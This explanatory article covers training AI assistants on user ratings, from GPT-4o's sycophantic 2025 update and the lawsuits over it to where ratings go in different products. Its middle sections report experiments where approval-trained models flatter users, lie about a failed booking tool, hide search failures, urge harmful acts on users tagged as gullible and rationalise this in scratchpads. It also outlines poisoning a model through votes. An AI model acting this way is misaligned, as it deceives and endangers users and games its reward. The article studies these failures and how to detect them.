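The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to check without knowing the weights of the reward signals, and much also depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. A spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had also done well on return visits, so that measure alone wouldn't have stopped the April update.

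The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some needed more time to move their work to the new model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

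OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. Some users were attached enough to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still use the retired models through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

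OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement that feedback from the model's admirers had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have trained on their ratings, or employees may only have read their complaints and changed the design. By then users could also choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Such settings have an advantage over training on ratings because they let one person have a warmer assistant without making everyone else's warmer.

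An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, since a friendly assistant can still tell someone that a business plan is weak. But a thumbs-up on a warm, flattering reply doesn't show whether the user liked the warmth or the flattery. A company that wants to keep only the warmth needs another source of judgement, such as the contractors OpenAI pays to mark down flattery.

### Allegations that the flattery was deliberate

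OpenAI describes the April update as a mistake, but several lawsuits allege that sycophancy was part of the design. In a complaint of 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI built it into ChatGPT to draw users into longer conversations, which brought the company more training data and subscriptions. The complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2022 test suggesting that language models were already prone to it.

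Another complaint from the same month concerns Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in July 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the April update made the model more sycophantic and that OpenAI had designed it to keep people talking. As evidence that the company "knew exactly what it was doing", the complaint quotes OpenAI's post of 29 April. But in the quoted passage OpenAI admits to an oversight rather than to intent.

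The complaint's first example of the model's changed tone is from 21 April, three days before the rollout began, and Carrier died about two months after the rollback. If the conversations took place as Tech Justice Law Project describes, they are better evidence about the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept than about the one it withdrew. That would fit the reports that GG was also sycophantic.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that these states treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Including Florida's case, similar claims are now before courts in nine states, and many of the private lawsuits have been combined into one proceeding in California.

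The public evidence supports part of the accusation. OpenAI measured how often people came back, preferred a version that brought them back more often, and released it despite its own testers' doubts. The evidence doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Intent may matter a great deal to a court, but it matters less to someone designing a reward signal, because a model rewarded for approval can learn to flatter even if its developers don't intend it.

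An investigation of OpenAI may reveal more details. It began on 12 June 2026, when New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and that investigators also want details about sycophancy. Those records could include what OpenAI left out of its posts, such as how much weight it gave thumbs ratings and the results of any ablation.

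## What experiments show about training a model to be liked

OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o don't separate the effect of thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes in the update. An experiment can separate them because the researchers control what earns a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on its users' approval, and it learned to lie and to encourage people to harm themselves.

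### Training on approval alone

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on those labels with KTO, and the updated assistant held the next round of conversations. They continued until the ratings stopped rising, then tested the highest-rated version, which a company would probably have released.

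| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble, steal or take drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | A successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | To lie that it had worked, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A risky choice that turned out to be enjoyable | To leave out the risks, so that more users made that choice |
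| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In one advice conversation, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The trained model replied that missing one dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of harmful replies rose to 100% for users who rewarded them.

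The researchers were surprised by how quickly the model learned to give harmful replies, because KTO can only reinforce replies the model already produces, and safety training had made harmful ones rare. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the process. If a slightly more indulgent reply gets a better rating, training makes the model a little more indulgent, and the next round builds on that change.

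### When only 2% of users reward harmful replies

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, where users can't see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy talk, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than have someone endorse their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful wish, with users who gave good ratings to sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, as an assistant with a memory would. The notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

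Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. One example compared its replies to two versions of Mateo, an invented restaurant owner who had shouted at his kitchen staff and his wife. Both sent the same message, and only the character traits in the notes differed. The model praised the independent Mateo for admitting the harm and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout more.

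The formula for the best possible assistant helps to explain why so few users were enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the notes, so the result is the same whether gameable users are 2% of the population or 50%. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, β is 0.1, and the reply a user likes scores 1 while the other scores 0. The harmful share then rises to 99.6% for a gameable user and drops to practically zero for anyone else.

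In practice the model also needs enough examples to learn from. The researchers argue in a blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share of the training data. They point out that a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

The model must also be able to tell the two groups apart. If it knew only that 2% of all users were gameable, a harmful reply would earn an average of 0.02 and a sound one 0.98, so it would do best to treat everyone well. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues:

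- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target the people who liked red. It did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible.
- When there were no notes but the opening messages differed fairly clearly, it also learned faster.
- When the opening messages gave little or no clue, the model had to judge from the user's next message. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

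So if a company trains on users' ratings, an assistant's memory can make the problem worse, because what it stores about a user may help the model predict what that user will reward. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, since the model usually has no information about the person judging its reply.

### What filters and safety training achieved

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples, taken from public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies, into every round of training. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

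The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter the conversations before training and veto the harmful ones. The team tried several versions, including one that turned vetoed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter changed the form of the deception. One user was thinking of buying a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The model trained without the filter claimed to have found tickets and invented a price. The model trained with the filter stopped lying but did not mention that the search had failed. Instead, it remarked that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect a hidden search failure. The filter missed such replies even though the researchers had instructed it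 to count hiding errors from the user as deception.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated. If the more indulgent of two acceptable replies consistently gets the better rating, the model may start to give replies more indulgent than any it was trained on. In that case, a company would need to remove the bad examples and also check which way its ratings lean, which is much harder.

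Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work. Each filter removes one form of manipulation, but the ratings still reward others.

### Why the standard tests missed it

In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Williams and colleagues report scores on three public tests, where lower is better. The first measures how far a user's hint about the answer to a quiz question sways the model. The second measures whether the model's opinion of a poem, argument or piece of mathematics changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often at least one of the model's 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

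| Model | Swayed by hints | Biased feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions included no notes about a gullible user, so the model treated the tester like one of the other 98%. The booking model's scores didn't change, because none of the tests checks whether a model lies about a failed tool. The scores were most misleading for the model trained with added safety examples, which did much better than the original on all three tests but remained harmful in therapy conversations.

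Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked trained models to think in a private scratchpad before replying, a few openly described exploiting the user. Far more often, the models argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, the model wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, then concluded that the doctors were wrong. Training had never involved the scratchpad, so it hadn't directly rewarded these arguments.

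### How far the result carries over to real products

The experiment was artificial in several ways. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the risky choice always turned out enjoyable. The gameable users were perfectly consistent, giving good ratings only to replies that supported their harmful wish. The main model was also small, even for 2024.

Williams and colleagues answer some of these objections well. They repeated the training on three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour emerged in those too. A different training method, in which the model only imitates the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. They concede that their simulated users don't represent users in general, but argue that they don't need to, because a model can learn to target even a small minority of real people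 who rate this way.

That reply depends on the minority producing enough ratings. At the rate in Google's coding logs, a million replies would yield only 120 ratings from users who make up 2% of the raters, and most of those would concern recipes or spreadsheets rather than a wish to gamble. A small application may therefore never collect enough examples. A billion replies would yield 120,000 ratings from the same share of users, which might well be enough.

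A better objection is that these models were trained only to increase approval, while companies normally combine it with other reward signals. Meta did so when it trained on hearts, and its assistant mainly became more cheerful, with a small rise in safety violations. The simulations are therefore best read as showing what approval rewards when no other signal limits it. A company can't use them to determine how much weight on approval is safe.

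Evidence from real products is suggestive at best. Williams and colleagues noticed that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companion apps whose makers trained on user feedback. But such apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and nobody has shown that the training caused the harmful replies. The GPT-4o update is better documented, and its flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, far fewer people would have had anything to report on social media.

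### Whether people rate flattery higher

The simulations assume that some people reward bad replies, and experiments with real people can test that assumption. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic replies, in both invented scenarios and live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and judged it more capable and more moral.

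People may not want as much flattery as that suggests. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini different personalities. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no added personality instructions. They first tested how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how accurate it stayed when a user kept pressing it to change a correct answer.

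| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then randomly assigned each person to one version. Two hundred people discussed policy questions with their version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and 198 others got its comments on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the baseline.

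If that holds more widely, a company that starts from an ordinary model would gain little in ratings by adding flattery, but would lose approval by making the model more accurate under pressure. Ratings would then mostly discourage improvement, which is harder to notice than a sudden increase in flattery.

Users' satisfaction was also a poor guide to how much the assistant had helped them. The final emails were about equally good with every version. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which may be the right response to a good counterargument, though probably an unpleasant one.

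Open flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirming replies, then fell when replies became plainly sycophantic. The drop seemed smaller for some personal conflicts, perhaps because people accept more validation when they are upset.

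One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) disliked open flattery because you tend not to take a "yes man" seriously, and several others felt much the same. Thirteen participants liked it when the assistant acknowledged their opinion and then asked them to consider another. But when the assistant agreed in a neutral tone, people could mistake this for genuine endorsement of their ideas.

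Together, these studies suggest that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, unless they recognise the agreement as flattery. Training on ratings might therefore produce an assistant that agrees with users in a measured, sensible tone, and release tests for gushing praise would not detect this.

All of these experiments measure an early reaction, usually after one conversation. Some harms would never appear in a rating of the assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, is about the effect on people's dealings with each other.

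### How users rated worrying conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude rather than running an experiment, where participants know they are being studied. They searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that the assistant might be "disempowering" the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements on their behalf, or taking over their personal decisions and actions. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of an elaborate persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

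Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe cases were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so the difference isn't simply due to people who talk about relationships giving higher ratings.

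The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted on Claude's words or judgements, which they often regretted. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that "it wasn't me". But ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, and users who haven't noticed a mistake can't lower their rating because of it.

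This is the best evidence so far that real ratings can favour harmful replies, but it is a correlation. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who wants a verdict on their partner may also be more inclined to give a thumbs-up than someone whose code won't run.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. An Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best answer to each prompt. Its picks were about as disempowering as the average answer, so it neither reproduced the preference found in raw ratings nor corrected it. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably produce more disempowering replies.

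### People who rate dishonestly

So far, the raters have been sincere. Even the users whom Liu and colleagues found praising a model for harmful replies may simply have liked the answers. But someone could also praise harmful replies to change the model for other people.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that in principle a single user with no special access could lastingly change a model that learns from feedback, using only prompts and votes. The researchers made models repeat invented facts, write less secure code and spread false financial news, and the changes affected everyone who used the model. Training on votes can therefore change what a model treats as true, as well as its tone.

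This doesn't show that one person could do the same to ChatGPT or Claude. A large company can discard suspicious ratings and combine the rest with other signals, and it may not train on votes directly. But having millions of honest users offers less protection on obscure subjects, because very few of them will have rated replies about those subjects. KTO's tolerance of mistaken ratings doesn't help there either.

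Researchers have begun to work on defences. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) presents a way to calculate how robust a learning system is against someone who keeps adapting false data during training. Its test on reward learning used a public set of helpfulness scores and a very simple reward model, so a guarantee for a full-sized assistant is still some way off.

In the meantime, a company can limit how much any one account's votes count, require agreement between unconnected users before it trains on a factual claim, and check new claims against a trusted source. If votes at the garden-centre chain began to favour pruning lilacs in winter, an employee could easily check that advice before the company trained on the votes.

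### Signs that a feedback loop is going wrong

A company that trains on ratings should be suspicious if approval rises while accuracy falls. Meta saw a version of this when its assistant gained hearts but became less helpful. To notice it, a company needs to measure accuracy independently of users' approval, such as with questions that have known answers. Some of the test conversations should include a user who pushes back, because Naveed and Fain found the largest differences there.

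A company can also look for the cause of higher ratings by breaking them down by subject before it looks at the average. If an update has made an assistant more capable, ratings should improve for practical questions too. Gains concentrated in role-play, relationship advice and other emotional conversations are more likely to come from warmth or agreement, and Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for harm in those same conversations.

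Harm confined to a small group is the hardest sign to detect. Suppose 2% of users receive harmful replies in 75% of their conversations and nobody else receives any. Only 1.5% of all conversations would contain harmful replies, and a reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 22% chance of finding none. A reviewer who did find one might reasonably dismiss it as an ordinary mistake.

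A better test is to copy what Williams and colleagues did with Mateo. The company sends the model the same message several times, changes only what the notes reveal about the user, and compares the replies. An outsider can try this on any assistant that lets users edit its memory, but only the developer can search the training conversations to find out which clue matters. It may be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

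## Where ratings given inside one application end up

The garden-centre customer pressed thumbs-down in the chain's chat window, so the rating went to the chain's database, and the AI company that rents out the model never received it. If the customer had asked ChatGPT the same question and rated the answer there, the rating would have gone to OpenAI, not the chain.

Who receives a rating matters because an assistant can specialise only if somebody trains it on its own users. Specialisation here means a lasting difference in weights between an application's model and its base model, fitted to that application's users. It has six conditions:

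1. The application has separate weights, either a full copy of the model or a small addition that no other application uses.
2. Whoever does the training has the right to use the data, from the users and from the model's owner.
3. The users give enough signal to learn from.
4. Somebody runs a working training loop that keeps turning new feedback into new versions.
5. The new version passes a release test against the old one.
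6. The gains can carry over when the owner replaces the base model.

Cursor, a code editor whose maker retrains its own model on what users do, meets all six conditions. Most assistants fail at least one, usually the first.

| Case | Whose model can a rating train? | What prevents specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | The provider's shared model | Nothing, for the product as a whole; individual users have no weights of their own |
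| Custom assistant, such as a GPT or a Gem | The provider's shared model, if the user's account allows it | No separate weights |
| Business deployment | By default, usually neither the shared model nor the customer's assistant | No separate weights, and usually no right to train |
| Developer's own product on a rented model | The application's model if the developer fine-tunes one; the shared model if the developer shares data | Usually too little signal or no training loop |

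### A general assistant, and the two GPT-4os

With ChatGPT, one company owns the rating button, the data and the model's weights. The company can therefore use a thumbs-down to train the model that everybody uses, as it did in April 2025. If the customer's complaint about the lilac improves the next version, every gardener who uses it benefits, not just that customer.

But ChatGPT is itself an application, and OpenAI has run it on a different version of a model than the one it sold to developers under the same name. Early in 2025, developers who requested "gpt-4o" through OpenAI's API got a version from August 2024, according to a reply in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on the company's user forum. People who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT got a newer version.

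Developers could also pay to use the newer version, under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". It cost $5 per million word fragments of input and $15 per million of output, against $2.50 and $10 for the ordinary GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *27th March 2025*). When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's version on 27 March 2025, it promised to bring the improvements to a dated model, one whose weights stay fixed, "in the coming weeks", according to a forum copy of its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). That model may never have been released, since the three dated versions of GPT-4o still listed as eligible on OpenAI's help page about data sharing are all from 2024.

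The update that flattered people also went to ChatGPT first. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers couldn't use it yet. So the version trained partly on thumbs ratings from ChatGPT ran in ChatGPT, while applications built on the date-stamped models were unaffected.

This comes close to specialisation, because the two versions had different weights for many months and feedback from ChatGPT's users had shaped at least one update. But OpenAI has never explained how much of the difference came from users and how much from its own engineers' decisions about style. OpenAI could create the difference only because it owned the model.

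The arrangement continues under other names. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 describes "chat-latest" as the latest model available in ChatGPT for paying users, and recommends the GPT-6.2 family for developers' finished products. Developers can pay to use the model behind "chat-latest", but according to its documentation, OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, they can't fine-tune it, so they can't train it further on data from their own users.

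### Custom GPTs and Gems

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, such as advising on shrubs. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it can include instructions, example prompts, uploaded files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. None of these is a set of weights, so the GPT itself can't be trained on its ratings.

OpenAI may still use the conversations to train its shared models, depending on the user's plan and settings. Any improvement would reach everyone who uses those models, including users of a rival gardening GPT.

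The maker of a GPT once had some control over whether chats with it were used to train OpenAI's models. In *Are chats with GPTs created by business/team users used to train models?*, a forum user quotes an OpenAI help page as promising this choice to makers who added files or outside connections, but the user couldn't find the setting. Participants in another thread, *Data privacy for latest features (GPTs and Assistants)*, had found a box for it, and one of them wondered whether ticking it would train only that GPT. It couldn't have, because the GPT had no weights of its own to train. On this question, OpenAI's current page on GPTs mentions only the user's plan and opt-out.

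Makers don't see much of their users' feedback either, and they can't read individual conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates GPT Store with ratings and expanded builder profiles* describes a form in which users could give a GPT one to five stars and send its maker an optional private email. The stars may also appear on the GPT's public page, according to OpenAI's *Building and publishing a GPT*. But a star rating applies to the whole GPT, so a maker whose average drops from 4.6 to 4.1 can't tell from the number that the problem is with lilacs.

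Thumbs ratings would be more useful, because each applies to a single reply. In *Better visibility into user behavior in GPT admin is a must*, one maker refuses to spend much time improving GPTs without seeing at least these ratings. Another doesn't know where the feedback goes and guesses that OpenAI reviews it. OpenAI's page on GPTs doesn't mention any way for makers to see the ratings.

Gems, Google's equivalent, also consist of instructions and files. Google's privacy notice lists instructions for Gems, along with prompts and feedback, as data it may use to improve its services, including its generative models. A maker's instructions could therefore help train the shared model even if the Gem itself learns nothing. People who build small apps in Canvas, Gemini's workspace for documents and code, can see far more than Gem makers can, because they have access to any data users share with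 the app and can save it elsewhere.

Both companies are retiring these products, and the migrations show what a custom assistant consists of. OpenAI is moving GPTs to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps, and has set 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces. Google made Gems on personal accounts read-only on 17 November and plans to remove them a month later. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* that a Gem's instructions, description, sharing permissions and supported files carry over into a draft "skill". If a GPT or Gem had learned anything from its ratings, the companies would need a way to move that too, and neither describes one.

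The maker of a public GPT may also lose its users when a plugin replaces it. OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that access to the GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin.

### A business deployment

A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Workspace gets the provider's assistant under a stricter contract, in which the provider usually promises not to train its main models on employees' conversations. Where Anthropic's exception for rated conversations applies, Anthropic may use the rating to train its shared models rather than a version for that customer.

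These promises protect confidential documents, but they also prevent the assistant from learning the company's habits through ratings. Suppose nurses at a hospital press thumbs-down a hundred times because the assistant expands an abbreviation wrongly. Unless somebody edits the instructions or adds a glossary, the next nurse will probably get the same expansion.

In *Copilot chat*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, Yarrick (2026) asked on behalf of customers whether the like and dislike buttons train the model or adjust its answers to the user. The people who replied wrote that ratings don't train the foundation model, and one added that they don't personalise replies either. The same person claimed that no setting removes the buttons for a whole organisation, but Microsoft's documentation for its office assistant includes instructions for administrators to turn feedback off. The thread shows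 what customers worry about, but it doesn't establish what Microsoft does.

With Copilot Studio, the customer builds the assistant and so sees the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The customer can stop collecting them by turning off the setting "Collect user reactions to agent messages". A security-conscious customer might well do this, and would then lose the counts that could have revealed the faulty abbreviation.

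### A developer's own product

The garden-centre chain rents a model and owns the rest of the application. OpenAI recommends this arrangement to anyone who wants an assistant on their own website, since custom GPTs work only inside ChatGPT. The chain designs the rating button, decides what to store and owns the resulting data. By default, ratings don't affect the shared model, and they affect the chain's own assistant only if the chain uses them.

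OpenAI acknowledges in its help page on data sharing that developers "face limitations in tailoring these models to evolve with their specific needs". As a remedy, it suggests sharing data that helps train OpenAI's own models. That could eventually give the chain a model that answers questions about pruning better, but its competitors could use the same model.

To get a specialised model, the chain would have to fine-tune one itself. It can do this with some rented models through the provider's interface, in which case the provider stores the new weights and only the chain uses them. It can also download a model with available weights and train it however the model's licence allows. OpenAI also charges developers less to use a model made by reinforcement fine-tuning if they share the data from that job.

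If the chain wants to train a model on rated conversations, it should tell customers that their questions may become training data and check whether the model's owner restricts what developers do with its output. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid using its models' replies to develop competing models. The chain therefore may not be allowed to use highly rated replies from one provider's model to train another provider's, even though it collected every rating itself.

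### How much traffic specialisation needs

Meta used 100,000 hearts, which took about 100 million replies to collect at one heart per 1,000 replies. At that rate, an application that gives 50,000 replies a day would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to collect as many. A garden-centre chain with 1,000 replies a day would need 274 years, even if it had the rights and the weights.

Other kinds of feedback arrive faster. The next table applies the rates from Meta's assistant and from the logs of Google's coding assistant to the application with 50,000 replies a day.

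| Signal | Share of replies | Signals per day | Days to reach 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 0.1% | 50 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs | 0.6% | 300 | 333 |
| Approval or complaint in the next message | 8% | 4,000 | 25 |

Developers of a small application who want to learn from its users should therefore read what users type after each response. The feedback in those messages is noisier than heart ratings and nearly all negative, but it is 80 times as common.

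Meta used 100,000, but that is not a proven minimum. Kleine Buening and colleagues got modest gains from 14,000 conversations without ratings, and an application with a narrow subject may need fewer examples than a general assistant. However, Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so an assistant that answers questions about compost would probably receive fewer than one per 1,000.

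Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Meta trained each version of its 70-billion-weight assistant on 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one to two days, or about 6,100 to 12,300 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is $18,000 to $37,000. A smaller model would cost much less. The people who clean the data, run the training and investigate strange results would probably cost the chain more than the chips.

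The release test needs traffic of its own. A common rule of thumb for an A/B test gives the number of replies required in each group as

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average rate of hearts in the two groups and d is the difference the test should detect. To notice a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 hearts per million, each group needs about 1.7 million replies. The application with 50,000 replies a day would have to run the test for 67 days. A rise as large as the 28% from Meta's more aggressive version would show up in about nine. Both figures assume that every reply is independent, so a real test would take longer.

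Meta could avoid some of this waiting by screening new versions with its reward model. But a company must first collect enough hearts to train one, so this doesn't help an application that lacks them.

Meanwhile, the base model keeps changing. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, at intervals of 62 and 48 days. An application built on that name would have had its model replaced before the 67-day test finished. Dated versions last longer, but their owners retire them too, and by then a better model is usually on sale. The chain should switch to the newest general model if that would improve its answers more than a year of fine-tuning would.

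### Memory, instructions and files that look like learning

An assistant without separate weights can still appear to learn, and customers may be unable to tell this from real retraining. Gemini's memory feature turns a person's past chats into what Google calls "personalized insights". Someone who mentions a north-facing garden in March may get advice for shade in June. Google tells users who want to stop this to delete the chat, which wouldn't work if the fact had gone into the weights.

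Custom GPTs use no saved memory or earlier conversations, so each chat starts fresh. If a GPT gives better answers in June than in March, it's usually because its maker edited the instructions or files, or because OpenAI changed the underlying model. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves GPTs that use it to a similar current one. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after it disappeared from ordinary chats. After that date, a GPT could start answering differently even if nobody had edited it.

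Files can also change without users noticing. Siddiqui reports that files attached to a Gemini skill from Google Drive update in real time. If an employee corrects the pruning date in a shared guide, everyone who uses the skill could get the right answer within hours. The correction changes the guide, not the model, but a customer who had complained that morning might reasonably conclude that the assistant had learned from the complaint. In a sense it had, if the employee read the complaint and acted on it.

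Product names can make it harder to tell whether an application uses a different model. In November 2026 OpenAI released models with names such as "gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare", which sound like specialised versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI describes them as existing models paired with a "harness" (the software around a model) that is tailored to clinical questions and limits web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. By contrast, it calls GPT-5.6 Cyber "purpose-trained", which implies different weights, but not that those weights were fitted to feedback from its users.

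For most applications, editing text is also the better way to use ratings. An instruction to prune spring-flowering shrubs after they bloom takes effect at once, anyone can read it, and an employee who finds a mistake can delete it. The instruction also meets the sixth condition, since the chain can give it to next year's model. Text works less well for things that are hard to write down, such as the tone customers prefer or the many small judgements behind a good product recommendation. Training works better for these if the chain can collect enough examples.

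### Separate adapters for each user or customer

A provider could give every customer separate weights without copying the entire model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that adjusts a base model's calculations while the original weights stay fixed. The standard method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces a large grid of weights W with

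W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, which is 0.4% as many. Training changes only those. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file that had to be stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Storage and computing limits therefore no longer rule out one adapter per customer. In *S-LoRA* (2023), Sheng, Cao and colleagues showed that one graphics chip can serve thousands of adapters on a single shared model. The garden centre, a hospital and a law firm could use the same base model at the same time, each with its own adapter.

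The evidence that personal adapters are worth having is mixed. In 2024, Tan, Zeng and colleagues trained one adapter per user on tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines in a user's style. The adapters outperformed methods that only put the user's history into the prompt, but the tests covered the 100 most active users, who had the most data to learn from. Salemi and Zamani compared the two approaches on the same collection of tasks that year. Compared with a model given no personal information, adding relevant pieces of a user's history to the prompt improved results by about 15% on average, a personal adapter by about 1%, and both together by about 16%. The adapters helped more when a user had supplied more data, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree.

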